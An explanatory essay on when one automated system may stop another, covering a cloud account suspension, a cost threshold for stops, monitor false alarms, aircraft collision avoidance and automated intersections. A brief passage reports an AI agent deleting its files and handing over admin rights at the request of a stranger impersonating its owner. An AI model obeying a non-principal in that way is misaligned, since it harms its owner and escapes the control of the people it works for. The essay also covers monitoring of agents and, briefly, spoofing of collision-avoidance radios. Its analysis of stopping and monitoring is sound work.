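# When should one AI system be allowed to interrupt or disable another?

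## What it means for one system to stop another

One automated system stops another when it halts, limits or replaces what the other is doing. Aircraft, stock exchanges and computer networks have had systems that can do this for decades, and AI systems that act on their own are now entering the same settings. Owners who switch off their own machines raise few questions. Stopping a system is more difficult to justify when the two systems work for different people or organisations, because a mistaken stop then affects someone who did not choose it.

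A 2026 outage at Railway, a company that hosts other firms' software, illustrates most of what is involved when one system stops another. At 22:10 UTC on May 19, Railway's automated monitoring detected that its service was failing. Nine minutes later, staff found that Google Cloud, which rents computing power to Railway, had suspended the company's production account. According to Khanduri and De Arkland's incident report for Railway, the company filed an emergency ticket with Google at 22:22 and regained access at 22:29. By then every machine in the account was off and its disks were out of reach. Full service returned at 07:58 the next morning, according to webhosting.today (2026). Until then, Railway's computers at other providers ran normally, but customers couldn't reach them. Railway says an automated action at Google had flagged its account "incorrectly", along with those of many other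 customers. Google had given no public reason when InfoQ (2026) covered the outage.

### The terms

Each system in that episode had a principal, the person or organisation it acts for. One acted for Google and the other for Railway. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a framework the Gradient Institute wrote for the Australian government, add that the principal is ultimately accountable for what the system does. An agent is an AI system that takes actions through tools or machinery rather than only answering questions. Reid and colleagues identify an agent by its loop of planning a step, acting, observing the result and starting again. They are mostly concerned with agents built on language models, though they note that self-driving cars and rule-based automation have such loops too. Neither system in the Railway case needed to be an agent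 for the problem to occur, because an account filter that can disable accounts according to a rule is enough to cause it.

"Stop" covers several acts that differ a good deal in what they cost and whether anyone can undo them.

Interrupting a system means halting an action, or pausing the system, so that it can resume. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a legal study of how societies halt dangerous machines, describes how the crew of a stalled train can clip a short wire across the rails. The signalling system then registers that stretch of track as occupied and sets the signals protecting it to stop, without anyone having to decide. The train behind, which may belong to another company, waits and then goes on, and its operator and passengers are delayed. Perez cites one British operator that counted 219 malicious uses of the passenger alarm in a year and more than 4,100 minutes of delay, or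 about 19 minutes per use.

Disabling a system means making it unable to act until someone restores it, as Google did to Railway. Google reversed its decision within seven minutes of the ticket, but the effects on Railway, and on customers who had no dealings with Google, lasted until morning. InfoQ quoted one such customer who had made an emergency move to Microsoft's cloud.

One system preempts another by taking precedence over it. The other system must give way but keeps running. For example, a driverless taxi that pulls over for an ambulance keeps its passenger and its route, but loses some seconds for the patient's benefit.

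A countermeasure is a defensive action that affects another party's system. It can be as mild as briefly blocking someone's network traffic or as severe as destroying a drone. In February 2026 the US military shot down a small drone over southwest Texas with a laser, and the drone turned out to belong to US Customs and Border Protection. The Associated Press (2026), in *US military used laser to take down Border Protection drone, lawmakers say*, reported that the aviation regulator responded by closing more airspace near El Paso. The War Zone (2026), in *Drone That LOCUST Laser Shot Down On Border Was Small*, reported that the restrictions were to last four months. The border agency lost its drone, and the closure also affected other users of that airspace.

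Who can undo a stop matters as well as whether anyone can. Railway could not switch its own account back on. Reid and colleagues call this "cross-boundary irreversibility" and list it among the risks of letting agents work across companies. They explain that once an action has taken effect in another organisation, the organisation that started it cannot reverse it alone, and any remedy is only as fast as the people or courts involved.

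### Ability and authority

Google had the ability to suspend the account because the account ran on its computers, and its contract presumably gave it the authority as well. Often a party has one without the other. Perez recounts a documented case in which an agent shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrative privileges because a stranger with no authority over it told it to. The stranger had only changed his display name to match the owner's.

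On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered the AI company Anthropic to block all foreign nationals from using two of its most capable models. The government claimed the authority to order this, but only Anthropic could shut off access. Anthropic had no way to sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew the models from everyone, including users the order did not cover.

Reid and colleagues describe three tiers of authority over AI agents. A single organisation that runs every agent can stop any of them. Several organisations that share a marketplace or platform can agree on rules, including rules about stops, but each gives up some control by doing so. On the open internet, no central party has the authority to enforce a shutdown, and any common rules apply only to those who volunteered to follow them. An agent can move from one tier to another without anyone noticing. For example,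 a firm's chatbot built for human customers leaves the first tier as soon as a customer sends an agent to talk to it.

Perez argues that a stop button is one part of an institution, and that a complete arrangement must specify four things: what can be stopped (technical affordances), who may stop it (interruption authority), on what evidence (epistemic triggers), and whose knowledge counts (epistemic standing). Technical affordances include how quickly a stop works and what damage it causes. Triggers and standing are easy to confuse. A trigger is the evidence that would justify a stop, such as a pressure reading above a limit. Standing determines whether a passer-by's, an operator's or a regulator's word is enough to establish or dispute that evidence.

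On an escalator all four answers are simple. The red button halts the whole machine, anyone may press it, the danger is visible, and recognizing it takes no training. Even so, people may fail to press the button when they should, or press it when they shouldn't. In February 2026 a man fell at the foot of an escalator in a station near Boston, and his shirt tightened around his throat. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes before a transit employee stopped the machine, and he died ten days later. Pressing the button for no reason is also dangerous, since the sudden halt can throw people down. Washington's transit authority long kept its buttons inconspicuous because it feared pranksters, but changed this after an escalator there strangled a rider.

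A chemical plant is harder to stop because cutting the power can cause the release operators want to prevent. Trained staff instead shut the plant down in a fixed order, guided by instruments. The person who first sees the danger may have no authority to act on it. After a fire at Chevron's Richmond refinery in 2012, California gave every refinery employee the authority to recommend a shutdown and the operator in charge of the unit the authority to order one. Staff can also misread warnings. At a DuPont plant in La Porte, Texas, in 2014, staff attributed control-room alarms to a familiar problem with condensate, and a toxic release killed four workers.

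Perez finds none of the questions settled for AI agents. The developer, the business that deploys the agent and the company whose computers it runs on can each stop part of the system, but none of them can stop all of it. The regulated firm largely judges for itself whether the evidence is sufficient, and the agent may be able to corrupt that evidence. Knowledge of the harm is scattered among the developer, deployer and user, who have no shared place to combine it.

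### When a stop pays

The question about evidence has a part that arithmetic can answer. Let *p* be the probability that the target is doing harm. Let *H* be the harm that a stop would prevent if it is, *C* the extra cost of a false stop, and *S* the cost of any stop, justified or not. Stopping saves *H* with probability *p*. It costs *S* every time, and *C* on top with probability 1 − *p*. So on average it pays when

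*pH* > (1 − *p*)*C* + *S*

Moving the terms in *p* to one side gives *p*(*H* + *C*) > *C* + *S*, and therefore

*p* > (*C* + *S*) / (*H* + *C*)

The right-hand side is the threshold. If *S* is as large as *H*, the threshold reaches 100% and no evidence justifies the stop. *S* can be that large. In July 2013, firefighters at Nantes, Quebec, put out a fire in the locomotive of a parked oil train and, following railway instructions, left the engine off. The engine had been supplying the air brakes. With it off, air leaked from the brakes, the train rolled down into Lac-Mégantic, and forty-seven people died. *H* counts only the harm that the stop prevents, so it is small when the stop comes after most of the damage, even if the total damage is severe.

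The rule comes from medicine. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) restates Pauker and Kassirer's original version, in which a doctor should treat when the probability of disease exceeds 1/(1 + *B*/*D*), where *B* is the net benefit of treating a patient who has the disease and *D* is the net damage of treating one who does not. Replacing *B* with *H* − *S* and *D* with *C* + *S* gives the stopping threshold. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* explains that doctors may treat malaria when it is not very probable, because it kills quickly, but want near certainty before they start chemotherapy.

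Pausing an agent can be justified on weaker evidence than disabling it, as some invented numbers show. Suppose that disabling a harmful agent prevents 100 units of harm, that any disablement causes 4 units, and that disabling a harmless agent causes another 20. Disabling is then worthwhile if the chance that the agent is harmful is above 24/120, or 20%. A pause prevents less harm, say 80 units, because some of the harm resumes or has already happened. But it also causes less, say 1 unit for any pause and another 5 if the agent is harmless, so the threshold falls to 6/85, or about 7%.

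On these numbers, disabling is worth 120*p* − 24 on average and a pause is worth 85*p* − 6. Disabling beats doing nothing once *p* passes 20%, but it beats a pause only once *p* passes 51%. Between 7% and 51%, a pause is the best choice, and its advantage is larger if somebody uses the time to investigate.

### What an alarm is worth

All this assumes that the stopper knows *p*, but in practice it must estimate *p* from an alarm. Suppose 10 of 10,000 agents are harmful, and a monitor catches 99% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. On average, it flags 9.9 harmful agents and 99.9 harmless ones, so the probability that a flagged agent is harmful is 9.9/109.8, or about 9%. That is high enough to justify pausing the agent, but less than half the probability needed to justify disabling it. Pausing every flagged agent gains about 183 units in total, while disabling them all loses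 about 1,447.

People tend to overlook how rare harmful cases are, an error known as the base-rate fallacy. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, applied it to software that watches for hackers. He imagined a small installation that logs a million records a day, about twenty of them left by intruders. If a detector misses nothing and falsely flags only one in 100,000 harmless records, two thirds of its alarms are real. If it falsely flags one in 1,000, about 2% are real, and Axelsson expected that nobody would bother to respond. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* starts from the same difficulty and proposes waiting-time policies that fall between acting on every signal, which is costly, and ignoring them all, which makes the detector useless.

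Lowering the monitor's false-flag rate matters most. With the figures above, disabling flagged agents is better than leaving them alone only if the monitor wrongly flags fewer than about 0.4% of harmless agents, and pausing them is worthwhile only up to about 1.3%. *RESCUE* (2026), a work on monitors for robots, derives a similar break-even rate by dividing the savings from early stops by the extra loss from a false alarm. *StopLoss* (2026) uses the term "false-kill rate" for the share of otherwise successful runs that a monitor cuts short. A monitor's accuracy alone doesn't determine whether intervening helps. In *Monitor Accuracy Isn't the Answer*, Jain and Vedam (2026) consider an owner who restarts an agent whenever a monitor predicts failure. With the monitor's accuracy fixed at 90%, the effect on the success rate ranges from a loss of five percentage points to a gain of 35, depending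 only on how likely the fresh attempt is to succeed. In all three works, a single owner gets the savings and bears the losses from errors, which isn't the case when the stopped agent belongs to someone else.

A pause also leaves time for a second test. If that test is as good as the first and independent of it, an agent that fails both has about a 91% chance of being harmful, and disabling it becomes the better choice. The assumption of independence is weak, because two monitors with similar training may raise the same false alarm. Reid and colleagues cite a comparison of more than 350 language models in which two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time.

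### What the rule leaves out

At the 20% threshold, four out of five agents that the rule would disable are harmless. Disabling them all may still do less harm overall, but their principals can object that nobody has produced evidence against their agent in particular. Courts have taken this kind of objection seriously. After the Deepwater Horizon blowout of 2010, the US government suspended deepwater drilling for six months, and a district court blocked the order because the government had assumed that every rig was as dangerous as the one that had failed. According to Perez, however, the government then issued a second order to the same effect, and an appeals court held that this was not contempt.

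The rule also doesn't account for consent. Two firms that join a marketplace whose terms allow a pause have each accepted the risk of a mistaken pause. The rule would give the same result if neither had agreed to anything, because the costs would be the same.

Somebody also has to choose values for *H* and *C*. Djulbegovic and colleagues add a weight for how much a patient minds the harms of treatment compared with those of the disease, and the threshold shifts accordingly. Doubling the weight on *C* in the example above raises the threshold for disabling from 20% to 31%. In medicine the patient can choose the weight, since the patient will live with the result, but a principal whose system is stopped usually has no say in it.

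Sometimes the parties disagree about whether there is any harm to prevent. When the US government suspended access to Anthropic's models in June 2026, it cited a demonstrated way around their safeguards. Anthropic replied that the method was narrow and already known, that other public models could do comparable things, and that no one had shown any harm. On that view, *H* was close to zero, and no value of *p* would have justified the order. Full access returned on July 1, after Anthropic trained a filter that blocked the method.

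## Aircraft that tell each other to climb or descend

When two airliners are about to collide, the harm to prevent is clear. Their operators only have to settle which aircraft climbs and which descends, and whom the pilots obey if a controller on the ground gives a different instruction. Since 1990, equipment on board has determined which aircraft climbs and which descends. Pilots know it as TCAS II (Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System), and ACAS is the international name for such equipment. The aircraft that chooses first preempts the other by sending it a message such as "do not climb", and both keep flying.

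According to a 2011 booklet by the FAA, the US aviation regulator, work on such a system began after two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon in 1956. Congress made it compulsory after a 1986 collision over Cerritos, California, and airliners with more than 30 seats had to carry it by the end of 1993. Europe followed in 2000. TCAS works independently of air traffic control and serves as a last resort when controllers have failed to keep aircraft apart.

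### How an advisory comes about

Each aircraft carries a transponder, a radio that answers queries automatically. Once a second, it broadcasts the aircraft's address, a unique 24-bit number. A TCAS unit that receives the broadcast queries that address. The reply contains the other aircraft's altitude, and the unit calculates the distance from the time the reply takes. TCAS queries distant aircraft every five seconds and threatening ones every second. TCAS gives no protection against an aircraft without a working transponder.

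From successive replies, TCAS works out how fast the gap is closing and how long it will be until the two aircraft are closest. Engineers call this time tau:

tau (seconds) = 3,600 × distance (nautical miles) / closing speed (knots)

A similar calculation gives the time until they reach the same altitude. When both times fall below a threshold, TCAS issues a traffic advisory, which tells the pilots to look for the other aircraft. At a second, shorter threshold, it issues a resolution advisory, which tells them how to manoeuvre. That threshold is 15 seconds just above 1,000 feet and 35 seconds above 20,000 feet. Longer thresholds would protect more airspace but cause more unnecessary alerts.

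Tau fails when one aircraft slowly overtakes another. At a closing speed of 10 knots, two aircraft a tenth of a nautical mile apart (about 600 feet) still have a tau of 36 seconds. TCAS therefore also applies a fixed minimum distance (1.1 nautical miles at cruising altitude) and a fixed minimum height difference.

To choose a resolution advisory, TCAS first projects what would happen if its own aircraft climbed or descended, and normally picks the direction that leaves more vertical separation. It then picks the mildest instruction in that direction that still leaves enough separation, which is 600 feet at cruising altitude.

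### One encounter in numbers

Suppose two airliners approach head-on at 450 knots each, one at 36,000 feet and the other at 36,100. They close at 900 knots, or a nautical mile every four seconds. The traffic advisory comes when they are about 12 miles apart, 48 seconds before they would meet, and the resolution advisory at about 9 miles, with 35 seconds left.

TCAS assumes that a pilot takes five seconds to react and then accelerates at a quarter of *g* to a vertical speed of 1,500 feet per minute. In 35 seconds that moves an aircraft about 710 feet. The lower aircraft is on course to pass 100 feet below the other. If it descends, it will pass about 810 feet below. If it climbs, it will cross the other's altitude and pass only about 610 feet above. TCAS avoids crossings where it can, so it tells the lower aircraft to descend. Telling it only not to climb would leave the gap at 100 feet.

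The lower aircraft's unit sends a message that restricts the other unit to upward advisories. If both crews comply at the same time, the gap reaches 600 feet about 17 seconds after the advisories, and TCAS then tells both to level off. If only the lower crew complies and the upper aircraft stays level, the aircraft pass about 810 feet apart. But if the upper aircraft descends at the same rate as the lower one, the gap stays at 100 feet even if the lower crew complies perfectly.

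### Who chooses first

Usually one aircraft detects the threat slightly before the other, chooses a direction and sends a message. The second aircraft must check for a message before choosing, so it takes the opposite direction. Occasionally both detect the threat at the same moment and choose the same direction, such as down. In that case, according to the FAA's booklet, the aircraft with the higher address reverses its choice. If the situation changes later, the aircraft with the lower address may reverse both advisories once, and the other must follow. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) simply calls the aircraft with the lower address the leader.

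The address is unrelated to which aircraft is heavier, carries more people or had the right of way. This makes it a good tie-breaker, since both units already have both addresses and there is nothing to negotiate. It would be a poor one if giving way were much worse for one side than the other, but here each aircraft usually changes altitude by a few hundred feet for a minute or so.

Katz and colleagues cite an estimate that TCAS cuts the risk of a mid-air collision about eightfold when one aircraft has it, and about 62-fold when both have it and their crews respond. The FAA's safety studies found that TCAS also causes some near-collisions, but that the total is less than a tenth of what it would be without the system.

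### From rules to a table of costs

TCAS consists of if-then rules that experts wrote by hand. Katz and colleagues explain that changing one rule can shift the collision risk or the number of alerts in ways that are hard to predict. The rules also project each aircraft's path as a straight line, but *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos, 2012) points out that sensors are noisy and pilots vary in what they do. As traffic grew, TCAS produced more and more unnecessary alerts.

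Its successor, ACAS X, looks up the answer in a table. For each situation, the table lists the expected cost of every possible advisory, and the system issues the one with the lowest cost. A situation consists of the difference in altitude, both vertical speeds, the time left and the previous advisory. To fill in the table, engineers assign a large cost to a collision and smaller costs to issuing, strengthening or reversing an advisory. They model the other aircraft as accelerating at random and the pilot's delay as random too. Then they work backwards from the moment of closest approach. If *c* is the immediate cost of advisory *a* in situation *s*, and *P* is the probability that situation *s′* comes next, the total expected cost is

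*Q*(*s*, *a*) = *c*(*s*, *a*) + Σ *P*(*s′* | *s*, *a*) × min *Q*(*s′*, *a′*)

The last term assumes that the system will make the best choice at every later step. The calculation weighs harm against false alarms, as the stopping threshold does, but also includes the option of waiting. If the penalty were 10,000 units for a collision and 10 for an advisory, a last-moment advisory would be worthwhile only if it lowered the chance of collision by more than one in a thousand.

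In flight, the exact situation is uncertain, so the system averages the penalties over the possibilities. In an invented example, an intruder will pass either above or below. Descending has a penalty of 5 if the intruder passes above and 50 if it passes below, climbing has the reverse, and waiting has a penalty of 20 either way. If the intruder is 70% likely to pass above, descending has the lowest average penalty, at 18.5. At 60%, that average rises to 23, so waiting is better. In the real table, too, when an intruder is at nearly the same altitude but still some way off, the best action is often to wait until its path is clearer. The table also gives no advisory in the last moments before some collisions, because neither climbing nor descending would prevent them.

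ACAS X uses the same coordination messages as TCAS and the same rule for choosing which aircraft leads, since aircraft with either system will share airspace for years. It applies a message from the leader by adding a very large penalty to every advisory that the message rules out. The penalty for a false alert is built into a table that manufacturers are given to install, so airlines don't set it themselves. ICAO, the UN's civil aviation agency, added the version for large airliners, ACAS Xa, to its international standards through *Amendment 91 to Annex 10 Volume IV*, which applied from November 2022.

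### Überlingen

The exchange between the two units only works if the pilots follow the resulting instructions. On the night of July 1, 2002, a Boeing 757 carrying cargo to Brussels and a Tupolev Tu-154 carrying passengers from Moscow to Barcelona were both flying at 36,000 feet near Überlingen, in southern Germany. The controller responsible for both, in Zurich, was working alone at two workstations while a colleague rested. Maintenance work had disabled the visual conflict warning and cut the direct telephone lines, so controllers in Karlsruhe, who saw the danger, tried eleven times to call him and failed.

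The BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), the official German account, gives the sequence in universal time:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 21:34:42 | Both crews receive a traffic advisory |
| 21:34:49 | The controller begins telling the Tupolev to descend quickly to 35,000 feet |
| 21:34:56 | TCAS tells the Boeing to descend and the Tupolev to climb, as the Tupolev's crew starts to descend |
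| 21:34:58 | The Boeing's crew starts to descend |
| 21:35:03 | The controller repeats his instruction to the Tupolev |
| 21:35:10 | TCAS tells the Boeing to descend faster |
| 21:35:19 | The Boeing's crew reports its TCAS descent, but the controller does not hear it |
| 21:35:24 | TCAS tells the Tupolev to climb faster |
| 21:35:32 | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet |

All 71 people on board the two aircraft died. In the Tupolev's cockpit, a pilot with no official function on the flight had pointed out the TCAS instruction to climb. The pilot in command replied that the controller was guiding them down.

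Simulations by Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation, showed that the first pair of advisories would have kept the aircraft safely apart if both crews had followed them. The BFU concluded that the controller's instruction came too late to preserve the required separation but would still have prevented the collision if TCAS had not reacted. Either plan would have worked alone, but the aircraft collided because one crew followed the controller and the other followed TCAS.

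TCAS could reverse a pair of advisories, but its designers had limited this to particular conditions so that frequent reversals wouldn't undermine pilots' trust. Those conditions never arose as the two aircraft descended together. Eurocontrol found that a modification developed before the accident would have triggered a reversal, and that the aircraft would have had enough separation if the Boeing's crew had followed it. A revised version of TCAS with better reversal logic was approved in 2008.

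### Why precedence had to be fixed in advance

The Tupolev's crew had some reason to follow the controller instead of TCAS. Their operations manual ranked his instructions as the most important protection against collisions, and the manufacturer's guide described TCAS as a backup to air traffic control. ICAO's procedures left pilots free to use their "best judgement". The Boeing's operator had based its training on FAA guidance, which was clear that pilots should follow the advisory.

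Good judgement is not enough here, because a crew ordered to descend has to know what the other crew will do, and the other crew has the same problem. The crews had 36 seconds between the advisories and the collision, and no time to ask. The controller could not settle it either, because he didn't know about the advisories, his radar picture updated only every 12 seconds, and another aircraft's call drowned out part of the Boeing's report. Any rule that both crews knew and followed would have been better than none.

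There were also reasons to put TCAS first. Its two units had exchanged messages to coordinate opposite directions, whereas the controller was directing only one of the aircraft. TCAS would also be of little use as a last resort if a controller whose mistake it should correct could override it. In October 2002, the BFU recommended that ICAO require pilots to follow a resolution advisory whatever the controller says, unless complying is too dangerous. The FAA's booklet now tells crews to follow the advisory if it conflicts with an instruction from the ground. Eurocontrol, as quoted in FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism*, said that advisories take precedence over everything except fundamentals such as avoiding terrain.

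Once a crew reports that it is following an advisory, the controller must not contradict it and is no longer responsible for keeping that aircraft away from others. The controller becomes responsible again when the aircraft has returned to its assigned altitude, or when the crew has finished the manoeuvre and the controller can see that normal separation is back. The weakness of this arrangement is that it depends on the crew's report. The FAA notes that most controllers can't tell that an advisory has occurred unless the pilot tells them, and the BFU recommended sending advisories to the ground automatically.

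### False advisories

If pilots must obey every advisory at once, they must also obey the wrong ones. They may ignore an advisory if they can definitely see the aircraft that caused it and keep clear of it themselves. That exception doesn't help when an advisory is caused by an aircraft that doesn't exist, because there is nothing for the pilots to see.

In January 2025, the US cybersecurity agency CISA disclosed two flaws in TCAS II. OpenCVE's *CVE-2024-9310* (2025) describes how an attacker with software-controlled radios could transmit false locations, so that fake aircraft appear on pilots' displays and may trigger advisories. The attacker's equipment must respond very fast, because TCAS measures distance by the delay of the reply, and each extra microsecond makes the fake aircraft appear about 150 metres farther away. The second flaw, described in OpenCVE's *CVE-2024-11166* (2025), affects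 aircraft with older transponders. An attacker posing as a ground station can set their TCAS to its lowest sensitivity, which disables resolution advisories. The attack seems to exploit a feature, described in the FAA's booklet, that lets ground stations lower TCAS sensitivity by radio. Pilots, controllers and the FAA never agreed on using this feature, and it isn't used in US airspace. CISA rated both attacks as highly complex and had received no reports of anyone carrying them out.

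False advisories have come from the authorities' own equipment, too. On March 1, 2025, crews approaching Reagan airport in Washington received warnings of aircraft that did not exist. Air Freight News reported later that month that the interference affected at least a dozen flights, some of which abandoned their landings. DroneXL (2025) quotes Senator Ted Cruz as saying that the warnings placed the threat above and directed some crews to descend. Descending so close to the ground could be dangerous, although below about 1,100 feet TCAS suppresses advisories to descend, and below about 1,000 feet it suppresses all resolution advisories.

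Cruz blamed the Secret Service and the Navy, which he said had tested anti-drone equipment on a frequency close to the one TCAS uses. Fortune (2025) reported that they did so despite a warning from the FAA. The Secret Service denied testing on that date, according to Flying's *Secret Service Denies Involvement in False TCAS Alerts*. However, House Transportation Committee Democrats wrote in a letter that the FAA had found the Secret Service operated its anti-drone system outside the agreed requirements. In *US government counter-drone testing disrupted DC flights in 2025*, Shepardson (2026) also gave the tests as the cause, citing the FAA and Cruz. The tests are the most likely explanation, and if so, a countermeasure aimed at drones triggered avoidance orders in uninvolved airliners.

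### Pilots, autopilots and drones

TCAS normally relies on pilots to carry out its advisories. According to the FAA's booklet, crews should disconnect the autopilot and fly the manoeuvre by hand. Some Airbus aircraft have an autopilot mode that flies the advisory while the pilots monitor it. This mode prevents the late and wrong-way pilot responses that have made TCAS less effective in practice, but it would follow a false advisory as promptly as a correct one.

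Drones have no pilot on board to look out for other aircraft. ACAS Xu, the version of ACAS X for larger drones, also tells aircraft to turn, partly because many drones climb slowly. *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (2026) lists its five horizontal outputs: clear of conflict, and a weak or strong turn to the left or right. Turns are harder to coordinate than climbs because two aircraft meeting head-on should turn the same way, such as both to their right, while an aircraft and the one overtaking it should turn in opposite directions. Katz and colleagues explain that the leader therefore looks up its message to the other aircraft in a separate table.

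The tie-break by address, as described, doesn't distinguish a drone from a passenger airliner. Right-of-way rules do, and they apply earlier, before a collision is imminent. Under Part 107, the US rules for small drones, a drone must yield to all other aircraft. In August 2025, the FAA proposed a partial exception for drones flying beyond their operators' sight. These drones would have the right of way over crewed aircraft that don't broadcast their position, except in places such as busy controlled airspace and the areas around airports. A drone can more easily avoid an aircraft that broadcasts its position, so the proposal would give pilots a reason to carry the equipment. But pilots without the equipment would have to avoid small drones that are hard to see from a cockpit.

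## Automated cars, emergency vehicles and right of way

Collision avoidance in the air usually involves two aircraft whose equipment follows one standard. At a road intersection, a dozen vehicles with different owners and manufacturers, some driven by people, may need to cross the same few square metres within seconds of each other. Fixed traffic rules can determine who goes first, the vehicles can negotiate by radio, or a computer at the intersection can grant permission. An ambulance complicates this because it is supposed to preempt everyone else.

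Cars can follow fixed right-of-way rules without communicating. For example, a car turning left gives way to oncoming traffic, whoever owns the cars. But the rules don't determine whether a particular gap is long enough, so each car has to guess from its sensor data what the others will do.

### Asking the other car

*Membership-based Manoeuvre Negotiation in Autonomous and Safety-critical Vehicular Systems* (Casimiro, Ekenstedt and Schiller, 2019) describes a protocol that keeps traffic rules as the default but lets a car ask for a temporary exception. It uses four messages: GET, GRANT, DENY and RELEASE.

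Suppose a car is about to turn left across the path of an oncoming car. An online service tracks the cars near the intersection and gives each one a list of the vehicles it must give way to, with a separate list for each manoeuvre. The turning car sends GET to every vehicle on its list, in this case only the oncoming car.

The oncoming car estimates when it and the turning car will each enter and leave the intersection. To allow for error, it makes each entry time earlier, and each exit time later, by a quarter of the time remaining until then. If the two widened periods overlap, it replies DENY. For example, if the turning car should be in the intersection from 4 to 7 seconds from now, the widened period runs from 3 to 8.75 seconds. An oncoming car due in 10 seconds counts as arriving in 7.5, so it refuses. One due in 12 seconds counts as arriving in 9, so it could agree.

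A car also replies DENY if it has already given precedence to another vehicle. Otherwise it replies GRANT and must then stay out of the intersection until the turning car has left. The turning car may enter only when every vehicle on its list has replied GRANT. If any replies DENY, the turning car sends RELEASE to free the others and soon tries again. It also sends RELEASE once it has crossed. When two cars are requesting precedence from each other, the earlier request wins. If the times are identical, the car with the lower identification number wins, much as aircraft use their addresses to break ties.

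Radio messages often get lost, and the protocol handles each loss differently:

| Lost message | What happens |
|---|---|
| GET | The oncoming car doesn't reply. The turning car's timer runs out, and it withdraws the request and asks again. |
| GRANT | The turning car stays out, withdraws the request and asks again, although the oncoming car had agreed. |
| DENY | The turning car doesn't treat silence as consent, so it also stays out and asks again. |
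| RELEASE | The oncoming car keeps checking the turning car's position and frees itself once that car has left the intersection. |

An earlier version put a time limit on each grant. If the turning car stalled halfway across, its grant could expire and another car could get permission to enter while the stalled car was still in the way. Without the limit, a stalled car can block the intersection until it moves, but no other car gets permission to enter.

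Casimiro and colleagues simulated this left turn with the oncoming car starting from 29 different distances. They compared negotiation with a risk estimator, which predicts what the other car will do and brakes hard if the danger seems high. Under normal conditions, the cars collided at five of the 29 distances with the risk estimator alone and at none with negotiation. In another nine sets of runs, the turning car lost all communication for one to three seconds. The cars then collided in 34 of 261 cases with the risk estimator alone, in none with negotiation alone, and in one with both, which may have been a fault in the simulation. The estimator also caused many unnecessary stops. When it worked alone, at most half of the cases in which the oncoming car braked hard were dangerous.

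Negotiation helps less against a car that ignores it. When the turning car drove on regardless of priority, collisions occurred at one distance with negotiation alone and at two distances with both systems. The simulations had only two cars, and messages that weren't lost arrived instantly.

A car that follows this protocol agrees to a request only if it expects that it won't have to slow down. Casimiro and colleagues call this approach "egoistic". This rule makes the protocol easy for owners to accept, but it would give an ambulance no special treatment.

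### Reserving a place in the intersection

A computer at the intersection can make these decisions for every vehicle. *A Multiagent Approach to Autonomous Intersection Management* (Dresner and Stone, 2008) describes such a computer, called the intersection manager. To request passage, each approaching car sends the manager its expected arrival time and speed, its size, and how fast it can accelerate and brake. The manager divides the intersection into a grid of tiles and simulates the car's path across them. If another car has already reserved any of those tiles for the same moment, the manager rejects the request, and the approaching car slows down and sends another. Otherwise, the manager reserves the tiles and sends a confirmation that specifies how the car may accelerate on the way through.

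No car may enter the intersection without a confirmation from the manager, so a lost message causes a delay rather than a collision. The manager doesn't steer the cars, and manufacturers don't need to know how it decides. It can also send an emergency stop message if it detects a serious problem in the intersection.

The manager serves requests in the order they arrive. *Autonomous and Semi-Autonomous Intersection Management* (2020), a survey of the field, reports that most research on such systems uses the same rule, though some designs favour the longest queue or certain types of vehicle, or hold auctions, which would let owners buy precedence. First come, first served treats owners alike and is also efficient. In Dresner and Stone's simulations, the average delay stayed within a second of the lowest possible. Their *Human-Usable and Emergency Vehicle–Aware Control Policies for Autonomous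 Intersection Management* (2006) summarises earlier simulations in which the intersection could handle five or six times as much traffic as one with traffic lights before queues grew without limit.

Human drivers can't make reservations, so they need traffic lights. Dresner and Stone propose that, when nearly all cars are automated, intersections give a green light to one lane at a time and let automated cars with reservations drive through red. In their simulation with 5% human drivers, average delays fell sharply, but in light traffic the human drivers waited longer than at ordinary lights. Dresner and Stone consider this worthwhile because the other 95% gain so much. A human driver might reasonably object to waiting at a red light while automated cars drive through it.

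### Making way for an ambulance

Dresner and Stone propose granting reservations only to cars in lanes where an emergency vehicle is approaching, so that the queue in front of it clears. Refusing every car except the emergency vehicle can trap it, because the cars ahead of it in its lane also have to stop. To test their proposal, they made one vehicle in a thousand an emergency vehicle and simulated 100 hours at each level of traffic. Emergency vehicles had shorter delays than average at every level, and their advantage grew as traffic increased.

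This solution still holds up cars whose paths never cross the ambulance's. *LIDSA* (Lakas, Ferrag and Debbah, 2026) proposes a narrower rule for an intersection without traffic lights. Vehicles declare which way they are going and how urgent their trip is, and a language model decides whether each approach should proceed, yield, or share the intersection with another congested approach at reduced speed. Conventional software then calculates each vehicle's speed. The model takes about 1.6 seconds to answer, so the system queries it when vehicles are 400 metres away and enforces its decisions from 200 metres, about 14 seconds later at 50 km/h.

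When an emergency vehicle nears an intersection, traffic on its own approach may proceed. Traffic on any other approach must yield if its leading vehicle's path crosses or merges with the emergency vehicle's path, and otherwise may proceed. This rule comes before any rule about congestion, so even a very long queue doesn't take priority over an ambulance.

Suppose traffic drives on the right and an ambulance comes from the south, 150 metres from the intersection and going straight on. Cars are also approaching from the north, east and west, all going straight on:

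- The car from the north passes the ambulance in the opposite lane, so it continues at 50 km/h.
- The car from the east would cross the ambulance's path, so it must yield. At 50 km/h, the ambulance needs about 11.7 seconds to reach the intersection and clear it. If the car is 100 metres away, it slows to about 31 km/h, arrives just after the ambulance has gone, and loses between four and five seconds.
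- The car from the west must also yield. If it is only 30 metres away, the speed that would make it arrive on time is below the system's minimum of 3 metres per second, so it stops until the ambulance is closer.

Stopping everyone would delay the car from the north without helping the ambulance. Any cars ahead of the ambulance would have to stop too, whereas under the *LIDSA* rule they keep moving. However, stopping everyone is safer if a car does something it didn't declare. If the car from the north turned left after declaring that it would go straight, it would cross the ambulance's path at full speed.

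The narrower rule still causes some unnecessary stops because it applies whenever two paths cross, regardless of when each vehicle would reach the crossing point. The car from the west could cross in about three seconds, long before the ambulance arrives, yet it is delayed by more than nine. A reservation system that checked the timing could let it through.

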